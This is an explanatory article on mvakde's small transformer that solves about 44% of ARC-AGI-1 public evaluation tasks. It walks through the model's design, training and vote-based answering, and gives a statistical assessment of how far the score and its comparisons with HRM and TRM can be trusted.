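# The 44% score on ARC-AGI-1 by a small transformer trained from scratch

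## The report and the puzzles behind it

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, first published in 2019, that researchers use to test whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In March 2026 an independent researcher who publishes as mvakde reported that a small neural network, trained only on puzzles of this kind, had solved 44% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set. According to mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, training the network from scratch took an hour and a half on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card from Nvidia, and cost 67 cents at rental prices. The code is public. The same approach scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the benchmark.

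The 44% score was not a record when it was reported, but it drew attention because the small transformer behind it needed so few resources. For years, plain neural networks solved almost none of these puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that no entry based on deep learning scored above 1% in the first public contest, in 2020. The systems that later did well mostly relied on large language models, which are enormously expensive to train, or on elaborate program search.

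### How the result came out

The project began in November 2025 with *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* (mvakde, 2025), which argued that existing solvers fell short because they left part of the available data "uncompressed", meaning roughly that they had not been trained to predict it. The idea came from three hours of solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by hand. In a December post, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde recalls guessing a rule from the worked examples and then correcting it on seeing the grid to be solved. The reasoning was that if a person learns something from that grid, a machine should too. According to mvakde, no one read the November post, so the next step was to build such a solver.

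A first version scored 12% on 5 December 2025. On 18 December mvakde announced a score of 27.5%, which cost about $2 and took two hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. This time the announcement spread widely on Twitter, where researchers argued at length over whether the method was fair. mvakde also forecast 50% within two weeks, but reaching 44% took eleven weeks.

An unfinished draft of mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents* was online by 3 March 2026, with notes about missing images and unchecked claims still in the text. mvakde dates the post 5 March on the blog's index page. The finished version, with the price changed to 67 cents in the title, was online by 19 April. Users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, didn't start discussing it until around the start of September. mvakde joined the thread, surprised to see the post surface so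 late.

In that thread, mvakde described being new to machine learning in December 2025 and using ARC to learn it. On a personal home page, mvakde goes by the first name Mithil, lists a degree in engineering physics from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and expresses an ambition to solve sample efficiency, which is how well a system performs for the number of examples it has learned from. The posts read like a beginner's notebook in places. The December post boasts about cost, but it also contains later additions in which mvakde calls an earlier statement too confident and lists other possible explanations for the score.

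### What a puzzle looks like

The AI researcher François Chollet released the puzzles as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. It was later renamed ARC-AGI to avoid confusion with other benchmarks called ARC. Each puzzle, or task, has two or more demonstration pairs (the median is three) and one or more test inputs. A demonstration pair is an input grid and its correct output grid. Grids are rectangles of at most 30 rows by 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten values, usually drawn as colours.

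Here is an invented task, easier than most of the real ones. In the first demonstration pair, the input is a black five-by-five grid with one blue cell in the second row, and in the output the whole second row is blue. In the second pair, the input has four rows and six columns, with one green cell in the bottom row, and in the output the whole bottom row is green. The test input is a black seven-by-seven grid with a red cell in the top row and a yellow cell in the fifth. Most people will work out the unstated rule, that a coloured cell fills its row with its colour, and will draw a red top row, a yellow fifth row and 35 black cells. To do this they have to apply the rule to new colours and to two coloured cells at once, neither of which appeared in the demonstrations.

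The solver has to produce the whole output grid, with the right dimensions and the right colour in every cell. It gets two attempts per test input, and the input counts as solved if either grid is exactly right, a scoring method known as pass@2. A system that got each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all hundred cells of a ten-by-ten grid right in only about 37% of attempts. A system can therefore have learned much of a rule and still score nothing for the task.

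ARC-AGI-1 contains 1,000 tasks in four sets, which differ in who can see them.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | Easier tasks that show the format and the basic concepts |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone, answers included | Harder tasks on which researchers measure their own systems |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | ARC Prize, and companies whose online models it tests | Checking reported scores, including those of commercial models |
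| Private evaluation | 100 | ARC Prize only | Scoring contest entries that run without internet access |

ARC Prize now runs the benchmark and its contests. The 44% refers to the second row of the table, so it means roughly 176 tasks out of 400. Anyone can download the answers to those tasks, so a score on them is meaningful only if the model was not trained on the answers.

The "answers" a solver must not see are the test outputs, the correct grids for the test inputs. Each evaluation task does include the output grids for its demonstration pairs, because a solver could not infer the rule without them. Much of the later quarrel over mvakde's method depends on this distinction between demonstration outputs and test outputs.

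Hidden test sets also become less reliable with reuse. Chollet and colleagues estimated that participants in four rounds of contests had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Each score can reveal a tiny amount of information about the hidden tasks, so entrants who keep whichever version scores best will end up with programs partly fitted to those tasks.

### What Chollet wanted to measure

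Chollet objected that systems can pass most AI tests through preparation alone. With enough practice, a program can excel at one task and remain helpless at a closely related one. In 2019 he proposed defining general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills and solves problems that its makers neither designed nor trained it for. ARC was a first attempt to measure this. Each task follows a different logic, so practising on some tasks should not, in principle, be enough to solve others.

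The puzzles assume what psychologists call core knowledge: that the world contains objects, that shapes can touch or enclose one another, and that small quantities can be counted and compared. Children typically acquire it before the age of four. The tasks require no language and no other facts about the world. The 400 training tasks are meant to expose a solver to all of these concepts before it attempts the harder sets.

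Chollet makes modest claims about what a high score means. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to cope with an unfamiliar problem rather than apply a practised skill. A system that fails the test can hardly adapt at all, while one that passes has some fluid intelligence, though passing gives little indication of how much it has or how close it is to a human being. mvakde likewise considers fluid intelligence necessary for general intelligence but far from sufficient, and told Hacker News readers that the 44% model was not meant as a general intelligence.

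Chollet and colleagues also concluded that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 can be solved by brute-force search and so says little about progress towards general intelligence. When they pooled all the entries from the 2020 contest, they found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one entry. The best single entry reached about 20% on those tasks by trying huge numbers of short programs built from ready-made grid operations. These results make any score in the forties less impressive, although the 49% combines many programs on the private tasks, whereas mvakde's figure comes from one model on the public ones.

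Chollet and colleagues cite a New York University study of human performance that assigned ten online workers to each public evaluation task. For 99% of the tasks, at least one worker found the solution. On the original private set, two testers scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. Because the 99% includes any task that at least one worker solved, the typical worker's score is bound to be lower, and comparing 44% directly with 99% would exaggerate the gap between the model and an ordinary person. The two kinds of figure can differ widely. On ARC-AGI-2, at least two people solved each task within two attempts, but the average human score was 60%, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

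ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 and keeps the grids and demonstration pairs, but its tasks are much harder. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes the first version as a challenge for deep learning and the second as a challenge for reasoning systems. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, has no worked examples and puts an AI agent into interactive environments whose rules and goal it must discover by acting. Systems have since scored highly on ARC-AGI-2 as well. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that four teams passed 85% on its private tasks in contest results released on 4 December 2026, against a winning score of 24% the year before. The 7% is very low compared with those four teams' scores.

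### The machine-learning terms

mvakde's model is a transformer, the type of neural network on which large language models are also built. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a fragment of one. Here nearly every token is a single cell of a grid, recorded as one of ten numbers, with a few extra tokens to mark things like the end of a row. From the sequence so far, the network calculates a probability for each possible next token. The program takes the most probable one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, and in this way writes out an answer cell by cell. The characteristic part of a transformer is a mechanism called attention, through which the calculation for one position can draw on the contents of other positions, some more heavily than others. For a puzzle like the one with the painted rows, this allows the colour of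 an output cell to depend on a coloured cell at the far side of the input.

The network stores everything it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers it calculates with. The 27.5% model had 28 million weights. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the grids the network produces.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. For a single token the usual loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. If the network gives each of ten colours a probability of 0.1, its loss is about 2.3. If it gives the correct colour a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The training loss is the average over the tokens in the training examples. An algorithm called an optimiser repeatedly makes small changes to the weights, one batch of examples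 at a time, using calculus to determine which direction of change would lower this average. A network can also lower its training loss by memorising the examples, so a low loss doesn't guarantee good answers on new grids. The evaluation therefore has to use outputs that the network has never seen.

Developers first pretrain language models on vast amounts of text, so anyone who adapts such a model to ARC starts with weights that already encode a great deal. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and has to learn everything from the puzzles, including the fact that grids have rows.

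A neural network's weights are usually frozen after training. In test-time training, the system also trains on each new task's demonstration pairs before attempting the test input. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman pioneered the approach on ARC in 2023, and by the end of 2024 it was hard to compete without it. Chollet and colleagues reported that, at that point, no system that predicted output grids directly with frozen weights scored above 11%, while the ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, reached 53.5% on the private set with test-time training. The typical contest entry fine-tuned a pretrained language model on each task separately, which in effect produced a slightly different model each time.

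mvakde's model has no pretrained stage to adapt, and there is only one model for all the tasks. It starts from random weights and learns the public training tasks and the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks together, in a single run, while the evaluation tasks' test outputs stay out of the data.

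## How the model learns the puzzles and answers them

The 27.5% and 44% models share one design, which mvakde described in the December post. The later post lists changes to it. An invented task with 3-by-3 grids can show how the design works. Each digit stands for a colour: 0 is black, 1 blue, 2 red, 3 green and 4 yellow.

```
First pair          Second pair         Test
1 0 0    1 2 0      0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 0    ? ? ?
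0 0 0 -> 0 0 0      0 3 0 -> 0 3 2      0 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 0    0 0 0      4 0 0    ? ? ?
```

The rule is to put a red cell immediately to the right of the coloured cell, so the last row of the test output should be 4 2 0. Red appears only in the outputs, and the rule has a direction. Both features cause difficulties when the program rotates and recolours the grids.

### A pair of grids as a sequence

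The program writes each pair of grids out as a single line of tokens. Its vocabulary has 14 tokens: the ten colours, plus markers for the start, the end of a grid row, the boundary between input and output, and the end. The first demonstration pair becomes:

> start 1 0 0 newline 0 0 0 newline 0 0 0 newline separator 1 2 0 newline 0 0 0 newline 0 0 0 newline end

This sequence has 27 tokens, assuming the last row of each grid also ends with a newline. A pair of 30-by-30 grids, the maximum size, would take 1,863. The network sets the width of its answer when it produces the first newline and the height when it produces the end marker.

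Each sequence holds at most one demonstration pair, so the second pair becomes another sequence. Many other solvers take all of a task's grids at once, with the demonstrations before the test input.

The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward part transforms each vector separately. The network uses the final vector at each position to calculate the 14 probabilities for the next token.

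### Positions in three dimensions

Attention works by comparing vectors. For the token at position *m*, the network calculates a query, *q*ₘ. For each token *n* that it can draw on, it calculates a key, *k*ₙ, and a value. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, write the weight of token *n* in the calculation for token *m* as:

exp(*q*ₘ·*k*ₙ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₘ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A query and a key with a large product get a large weight. The attention step outputs the average of the values, using these weights. The formula doesn't use a token's position in the sequence or in a grid, so the program has to supply that information separately.

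Position seems to matter a great deal in these puzzles. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that a vision transformer, a type of network that does very well on images, failed on most ARC tasks even with a million training examples per task. The paper's subtitle refers to the importance of "2D representation, positions, and objects".

mvakde supplies positions with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, the method that Su and colleagues proposed. RoPE takes the entries of each query and key two at a time and treats each couple of numbers as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns the query arrow through the angle *mθ* and the key arrow through the angle *nθ*, where *θ* is fixed in advance. The product of the two arrows is then:

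|*q*| |*k*| cos(*φ* + (*m* − *n*)*θ*)

The first two factors are the arrows' lengths, and *φ* is the angle between the arrows before RoPE turns them. The formula depends on the positions only through their difference, *m* − *n*. Tokens at positions 5 and 7 therefore get the same score as tokens with the same contents at positions 20 and 22.

The network can control *φ* because it calculates queries and keys with learned weights. Suppose *θ* is 1 radian. If *φ* is 0, the score is highest for a token at the same position. If *φ* is −2, the score is highest for a token two steps back, where the cosine is 1, and the cosine falls to about 0.54 for the tokens on either side. The network can therefore learn to attend to tokens a fixed distance away.

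A single cosine repeats about every 6.3 steps, so some distances would be indistinguishable. RoPE avoids this by using many arrows that turn at different speeds and adding their products. Su and colleagues set the angles to *θ*ᵢ = 10000^(−2(*i*−1)/*d*), for *i* from 1 to *d*/2. The first arrow turns by one radian at each step, and the last by slightly more than 0.0001 radians.

Su and colleagues designed RoPE for text, where a position is one number. Researchers have since extended it to images and three-dimensional data by splitting the vector into parts and rotating each part according to a different coordinate. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls RoPE a core component of modern transformers for all these kinds of data, but notes that the uneven parts slow down the hardware.

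mvakde uses three coordinates, which one can think of as column, row and plane. The start marker is at (0, 0, 0). The input grid lies on plane 1, with its top-left cell at (0, 0, 1). The separator is at (0, 0, 2), and the output grid lies on plane 3, with its top-left cell at (0, 0, 3). The end marker is at (0, 0, 4). The two grids are thus stacked, with each output cell directly above the input cell in the same row and column.

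Because RoPE depends only on differences between positions, every such pair of matching cells has the same relative position, (0, 0, 2), in a grid of any size. If the program counted positions along the sequence, matching cells would be 13 tokens apart in the 3-by-3 example, 111 apart in a 10-by-10 task and 931 apart in a 30-by-30 one. The network would have to infer the grid's size before it could calculate the distance. Within a grid, the cell above is always one row away in mvakde's scheme, but along the sequence it would be 4 tokens back in a 3-by-3 grid and 11 back in a 10-by-10 grid.

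After the network writes the blue corner cell of the first demonstration's output, it has to predict the next token. A coloured cell lies directly below that corner on the input plane, so the next token should be red. To copy an unchanged cell, the network has to read the input cell two planes down and one column to the right, because it always predicts the next token. That offset is also constant, except at the beginning of a row.

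mvakde's friends often suggested two-dimensional RoPE, but mvakde never tried it because mvakde thought it would make the network learn the size of the grid in a roundabout way. In the later post, mvakde suspects that RoPE itself has a weakness, because it mixes information about position and content. The formula adds *φ*, which depends on the contents of the two tokens, to (*m* − *n*)*θ*, which depends on their positions, inside the same cosine. A change in content can therefore shift the distance at which the score is highest. mvakde suggests that an alternative called PoPE would do at least as well, but reports no test of it.

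### The task embedding

With tokens and positions alone, the network would have no way to choose a rule. A grid with one yellow cell could belong to any of hundreds of tasks. The program therefore gives each task a vector of its own, the task embedding, and adds it to the vector of every token in that task's sequences. For the yellow cell in the example, the first layer of the network receives

(vector for "yellow") + (vector for this task)

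and RoPE supplies the position when attention does its work. The task embedding starts out without any information about the rule. Training adjusts it along with the rest of the weights, but only the sequences of its own task affect it directly. All the tasks together shape the weights in the layers.

The shared weights can therefore hold operations that many tasks need, such as copying a cell or checking its neighbour. The task embedding has to hold the details that distinguish this task from others (that the new cell is red, and that it belongs on the right). mvakde chose the design with this division in mind, as part of a wider theory about data compression.

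When the network answers, it receives the start marker, the test input, the separator and the task embedding. It doesn't receive the demonstration pairs again, so everything it needs from them must already be in the embedding and the weights. Leaving them out keeps the sequences short. In the example, the network starts from 14 tokens, and the two demonstrations would add about 50 more. However, the trained model has no embedding for an unfamiliar task, so it can't attempt one until it has been trained on that task's demonstration pairs.

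The embeddings for all 800 public tasks would make up only about 2% of the model's weights. A standard transformer layer has about 12*d*² weights, where *d* is now the length of the token vectors, so a model with 28 million weights in four layers probably uses vectors of roughly 760 numbers. At that length, the embeddings would contain about 600,000 weights.

HRM (the Hierarchical Reasoning Model) and TRM (the Tiny Recursive Model), two earlier small models for ARC, use far more embeddings. According to mvakde, they learn a separate one for each pair, which encourages the model to memorise that pair's answer. A single vector for the whole task has to work for every pair and every altered version of it, so it favours what they have in common. This argument is reasonable for the embedding, but the 28 million shared weights could still memorise much about the 800 public tasks' demonstration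 pairs, which number only a few thousand.

### Joint training and the two loss functions

A single run covers all the tasks, so a batch may contain the first pair of the example task, a pair from an easy training task and a pair from a difficult evaluation task. After each batch, the optimiser updates the shared weights and the embeddings of the tasks in that batch.

In training, the network can predict every token of a sequence in a single pass, because the correct earlier tokens are already available. When it answers a test input, it has to build on the tokens it has just produced, so a wrong cell near the top of the grid can lead to further errors below.

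The two versions differ in which predictions count towards the loss. Let *T* be the number of tokens in a sequence, and let *p*(*t*) be the probability that the network gives to the correct token at place *t*, given the earlier tokens and the task embedding. The 27.5% model uses the whole sequence:

loss = −[ln *p*(2) + ln *p*(3) + … + ln *p*(*T*)] / (*T* − 1)

The 44% model counts only what comes after the separator, which is at place *S*:

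loss = −[ln *p*(*S* + 1) + ln *p*(*S* + 2) + … + ln *p*(*T*)] / (*T* − *S*)

In the example, *T* is 27 and *S* is 14, so the first loss averages 26 predictions. The second averages the last 13 of them, if it includes the end marker.

Once the network has learned the rule, it can predict the output in the example with near certainty, and the loss on those tokens can fall almost to zero. The input can never become this predictable, because its coloured cell can be in any of six places (the last column has no room for a red cell to its right) and can have any of eight colours. If these 48 inputs are equally likely, even a perfect predictor has a total loss of at least ln 48, or about 3.9, on the input tokens. The network can still learn that inputs in this task contain exactly one coloured cell and no red. mvakde hoped that such regularities would help the network form better concepts.

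A loss on inputs also lets the model learn from a grid whose output is missing. The 27.5% model was trained this way on the evaluation tasks' test inputs, which was the main reason people on Twitter argued over whether the method was fair. From the same tasks, the 44% model was trained only on the demonstration pairs.

In an early draft of the later post, mvakde wrote that dropping the input tokens left performance about the same and made the results steadier. The finished post reports that training loss and test loss were both worse with the new loss, yet the model scored better. This is possible because the score counts complete grids. If the model gives the right colour a slightly lower probability in every cell, its loss rises, but its answer is still correct as long as that colour remains the most probable one in each cell.

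### Augmentation

Two demonstration pairs are very little to learn a rule from, so the program makes more by altering a task's grids in ways that should leave the puzzle essentially the same. This is called augmentation.

A grid has eight orientations: four rotations, each with or without a reflection. The program reorients the input and the output in the same way. After a quarter turn clockwise, for instance, the first demonstration has its blue cell at the top right and its red cell directly below it.

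The other kind of change permutes the colours. Black stays the same and the other nine colours trade places, so blue might become orange throughout the task. There are 362,880 ways to do this. The 27.5% model used 100 of them in each of the eight orientations, for 800 versions. By mvakde's count, HRM and TRM use 1,000.

Augmentation discourages memorisation. A network that had memorised "blue in the corner, red beside it" would fail on the orange version. A network achieves the lowest loss across all the versions by learning a relation between cells that holds for any colour.

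The drawback of augmentation is that it builds in human knowledge that rotating or recolouring a puzzle preserves it. mvakde strongly dislikes this and calls it contrary to the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-built knowledge. In December mvakde planned to remove augmentation altogether, but the 44% model still relies on it, though with fewer versions.

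### Answering by vote

The program also uses augmentation when it answers. It makes many altered copies of the test input, and the network solves each one separately. The program then reverses the alteration in each answer and counts how often each resulting grid occurs.

In one copy of the test input, the program rotates the grid a quarter turn clockwise and changes yellow to blue. The yellow cell at the bottom left becomes a blue cell at the top left. The rotation also turns "to the right of" into "below", so a network that has learned the rule puts a red cell below the blue one. The program then changes blue back to yellow and rotates the grid a quarter turn anticlockwise, which gives the correct last row, 4 2 0.

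Suppose the program makes eight copies, and that after it has reversed the changes the answers are as follows.

| Answer | Votes | Submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Red cell to the right of the yellow one | 4 | Yes |
| Red cell above the yellow one | 3 | Yes |
| No red cell | 1 | No |

The program submits the two most common grids as its two attempts. The test input counts as solved because one of them is correct. It would still count if the grids in the first two rows had swapped vote totals.

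The network always takes the most probable token, so without the altered copies it would give the same answer every time. Voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If 80 copies out of 800 lead to the correct grid and the other 720 lead to hundreds of different wrong ones, the correct grid can win with a tenth of the votes. Voting doesn't help when the network makes the same mistake in most of the copies.

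The model solves 800 copies of each test input, so the 400 evaluation tasks require at least 320,000 answers. *27.5% on ARC-AGI in just $2 using a 28M transformer*, the description that accompanies the code, reports about 127 minutes for training and 49 for answering, on two types of A100 processor.

### From 27.5% to 44%

Most of the changes between the first version and the second were well-known improvements. mvakde attributes the largest gains in score to a more modern architecture, more diverse and better shuffled data, and twice as many layers. The main savings came from fewer augmentations, a different optimiser and faster attention routines. mvakde doesn't give a separate score for each change, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

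| Part | 27.5% model | 44% model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 8 |
| Feed-forward part | GELU | Gated (SwiGLU) |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Optimiser | AdamW | NorMuon, plus AdamW |
| Tokens in the loss | Whole sequence | Output only |
| Augmented versions | 800 | Far fewer |
| Label for orientation | None | A learned vector |
| Extra data | ConceptARC | Broader sources |
| Training batches | Grouped by length, padded | Random, packed |

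*Architecture.* Eight layers allow the network twice as many successive steps of calculation as the first version. The feed-forward part of each layer also changed. In the first version, it multiplied a vector by a matrix of weights, applied a smooth switching function called GELU and multiplied the result by a second matrix. The gated version, SwiGLU, calculates two intermediate vectors, *a* and *b*, and multiplies each entry of *b* by *a*/(1 + e^(−*a*)), using the corresponding entry of *a*. One feature of a grid can then switch another on or off, because this factor lets the information in *b* through when the entry of *a* is large and positive, and blocks it by falling close to zero when the entry is strongly negative.

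Normalisation keeps the entries of a vector within a steady range from one layer to the next. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which replaced it, skips the subtraction and divides by the square root of the average squared entry.

The first version trained on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks and ConceptARC, another collection of puzzles in ARC's format, but left out ARC-AGI-2. The newer program can also use ARC-AGI-2 and filtered tasks from other collections. The filtering is important because ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share some tasks. In December, mvakde warned against mixing them when testing on the public evaluation set.

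The first version of the shuffling applied the same colour permutation to every task throughout a pass over the data. The improved second version chooses a colour permutation and an orientation for each example. It discards duplicate altered inputs, which are common with nearly empty grids like those in the example, and goes through the remaining versions of a task in random order before repeating any. As a result, the network receives fewer but more varied versions.

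*Ambiguous versions.* Two further changes deal with the difficulties in the example. The first version gave every copy of a task the same embedding, regardless of orientation. Reflecting the first demonstration in the diagonal from top left to bottom right leaves the blue cell in place but moves the red cell from its right to below it. The 27.5% model would therefore receive two identical inputs with the same embedding but different correct outputs, and at best it could give each output a probability of one half.

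The second version adds a learned vector for the orientation to every token, so the network can tell the two cases apart. mvakde reports that this raised the score only very slightly. This may be because many rules have no direction, or because two attempts can make up for the ambiguity. In four of the eight orientations of the test input, the red cell belongs beside the yellow one, and in the other four it belongs above or below it. A network that always put the red cell beside the yellow one would get four grids right. Once the program reversed the changes, the other four would show the red cell above the yellow one. The program would submit both answers and solve the task.

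Colours that appear only in outputs cause a similar problem. The first version permuted all nine colours, including these. If red became green in a copy of the example, the network could not infer the new colour from the input, which contains no red. The second version leaves such colours out of the permutation, so the added cell is red in every copy.

AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, a newer method, treats a matrix of weights as a unit and evens out the update so that a few dominant directions don't take up most of it. mvakde found that Muon trained much faster than AdamW, but the loss hovered near the end of training instead of settling. Sharply reducing the step size or the momentum (the share of earlier updates that carries over into the next) helped, but mvakde didn't want to make such changes by hand. The problem disappeared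 with NorMuon, a variant that also balances the updates of individual neurons. Training still uses AdamW in an auxiliary role.

The second version also changes the step size schedule. The step size used to rise briefly and then fall along a cosine curve. Now it rises, stays constant for a time, and then falls in a straight line.

*Packed sequences.* A batch is normally rectangular, so the program has to pad short sequences with empty tokens. If the 27-token example shared a batch with a pair of 30-by-30 grids, it would need 1,836 empty tokens. The first version limited the waste by grouping sequences of similar length, so the batches weren't truly random. The second version joins the sequences end to end and records where each one begins, and an attention routine called FlashAttention keeps them separate. This removes the padding and makes random batches practical. mvakde lists the change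 only as a gain in speed, but it probably helped with the shuffling too.

mvakde's posts on the 44% model don't state how many weights it has, how long its vectors are or how many augmentations it uses. Anyone who needs exact settings would have to look for them in the public code, mdlARC. If the vectors kept their length, eight layers would have about 56 million weights, twice as many as before, but that is an estimate from the number of layers alone.

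## What the 44% and the 67 cents measure

A score of 44% on 400 tasks means the model solved about 176 of them. This is a count for those tasks and that training run, but most readers take it as an estimate of how well the method would do on other puzzles of the same kind, and an estimate has a margin of error.

### The margin of error

The usual way to calculate the margin is to treat the 400 tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of that share is:

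√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error for a score of 44% on 400 tasks is about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% range, which is 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 39% to 49%. This range is only a rough guide because Chollet and his colleagues didn't draw the tasks at random from a pool.

In the April version of the post, mvakde claimed that the transformer matched TRM and outperformed HRM. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a variant of TRM scored 50.0%, 5.4 points above TRM's published result, which puts that result at 44.6%. HRM's developers reported 41%. The table gives the range for each score and HRM's result on hidden tasks.

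| Model and test | Score | Tasks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% model, public evaluation set | 44% | 400 | 39–49% |
| TRM, public evaluation set | 44.6% | 400 | 40–49% |
| HRM, public evaluation set | 41% | 400 | 36–46% |
| HRM, semi-private set | 32% | 100 | 23–41% |

The transformer's score differs from TRM's by only two or three tasks. However, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so one model could actually be five points better than the other.

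The claim that the model beats HRM is weaker. Its lead is three percentage points, or about 12 tasks, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time. By 1 September mvakde had revised the post to describe the model as scoring the same as TRM and HRM, which fits the evidence better.

A sharper test is possible because both models were tested on the same 400 tasks. Tasks that both solved or both failed don't help decide which model is better, so the test uses only the rest. Suppose the 44% model solved 20 tasks that HRM failed, and HRM solved 8 that the 44% model failed. If the models were equally good, each of these 28 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur only about 4% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence that the 44% model is better. If the split were 62 to 50, the lead would still be 12 tasks,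 but equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. A 12-task lead would be convincing only if the models' results differed on no more than about 30 tasks.

### Several runs, and the 55%

The score also varies between runs. The weights start out random and the program shuffles the training data, so the same model trained twice solves a different set of tasks each time. mvakde doesn't report an average or a spread for the 44% model. If 44% was the best of several runs, a typical run would score somewhat lower.

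*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on a different ARC solver, reports an average score of 33.06% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks and a best result of 34.86%. Anyone who saw only the best result would overestimate the system's average by 1.8 points.

When mvakde counted every task that at least one of several runs had solved, the score rose to 55%, or about 220 tasks. mvakde presents this as evidence that the design could reach 65% with few modifications, and says a number of other tasks are "almost" solved.

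The 55% pools five runs and counts a task as solved if any of their grids is right. With two grids per run, that would be up to ten grids per test input, but the rules allow only two. No single set of submitted answers would earn 55%, so it isn't a score. To earn it legitimately, the program would have to choose the right two grids without seeing the answer.

A pooled count also rises with the number of runs even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving each of 100 difficult tasks. It will solve about 10 in a single run, but five runs together will solve about 41. The 49% that Chollet and his colleagues obtained by pooling the entries to the 2020 contest has the same limitation. The program might still get part of the gain from pooling legitimately. It already takes a vote among altered copies of a test input, and it could extend the vote to several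 trained models, at several times the cost.

The pooled count also matters for the comparison with HRM, because it indicates how much the runs differ. If there were three runs and each solved 176 tasks, pairs of runs must have disagreed on at least 44 tasks on average. Two different models would probably disagree on more tasks than two runs of the same model, so a task-by-task comparison would be unlikely to turn a lead of 12 tasks into firm evidence.

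### How a public score can flatter a model

The margin of error accounts only for random variation. A score on the public evaluation set can also be biased upward, even if the model never trains on a test output.

The researcher may fit the design to the public tasks. mvakde lists 15 changes that affect training, including new settings for the optimiser, the number of passes over the data, the number of augmentations and the network's depth. Three groups of weights have their own settings for weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. A researcher normally tries several versions of such settings and keeps whichever scores best. Some of the versions kept this way score best because they happen to suit these 400 tasks, not because they are better in general.

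Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 20 will, on average, score about 2.8 points above the mean. Choosing it raises the reported score by that much but doesn't improve performance on new tasks. These figures are invented, but ordinary tuning of this kind could plausibly account for a few points of the 44%. It is unlikely to account for most of the score, because the model still has to produce entire grids it has never seen.

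Duplicate tasks could distort the score more, because the two versions of the benchmark share some tasks and the newer program can train on both. Public training set files include the test outputs. If one of the 400 evaluation tasks also appeared in a training set, and the program trained on everything in the file, the model would train on the grid it later has to produce. The copy would have a separate task embedding, but both embeddings would learn from the same demonstration pairs and might end up similar. The shared weights would also have learned the correct output in many orientations and colours.

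mvakde was aware of this danger, but doesn't explain how the newer program's filter recognises a duplicate or which of the supported collections went into the 44% run.

One entry in the list of changes suggests the risk is smaller than it first appears. Each ARC file has a "train" part, which holds the demonstration pairs, and a "test" part, which holds the test inputs and outputs. The first program built its training data from both parts, leaving out the evaluation answers, but the new one uses only the "train" part. If it does so for every collection, a duplicate task's test output also stays out of training, unless the second version of the benchmark splits the task's pairs differently. The most direct check would be to train the model on ARC-AGI-1 alone and see whether the score changes.

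### Scores on hidden tasks

Hidden tasks guard against both problems, since a researcher can't tune a design on them directly or find copies of them in a public collection. One participant in the September discussion on Hacker News pointed out that the model might be badly overfitted and the public score wouldn't show it. mvakde agreed that the private set was the true measure.

A model of this kind has to train on each task's demonstration pairs first, so the organisers of a hidden test have to run the entire program, including training. ARC Prize did this for HRM in 2025, and HRM solved 32% of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with the 41% its developers had reported on the public set.

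ARC Prize called the drop "on the high side of normal variation". The organisation hasn't matched the two ARC-AGI-1 sets in difficulty, so a model's scores on them can differ without any overfitting. It also reasoned that an overfitted model's score could have fallen to around 10% or less, which didn't happen. Chance may also explain part of the drop, because with only 100 hidden tasks, the margin of error on the nine-point difference is about ten points.

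HRM is a useful precedent because it also learns from the demonstration pairs of the tasks it will be tested on and answers by vote. If the 44% model also lost nine points, it would score 35% on the semi-private set, and if it lost the same proportion of its score as HRM, it would score 34%. Either result would still be remarkable for a small network trained from scratch. But these estimates rely on one other model, and mvakde's program could have been tuned more or less heavily to the public tasks than HRM was.

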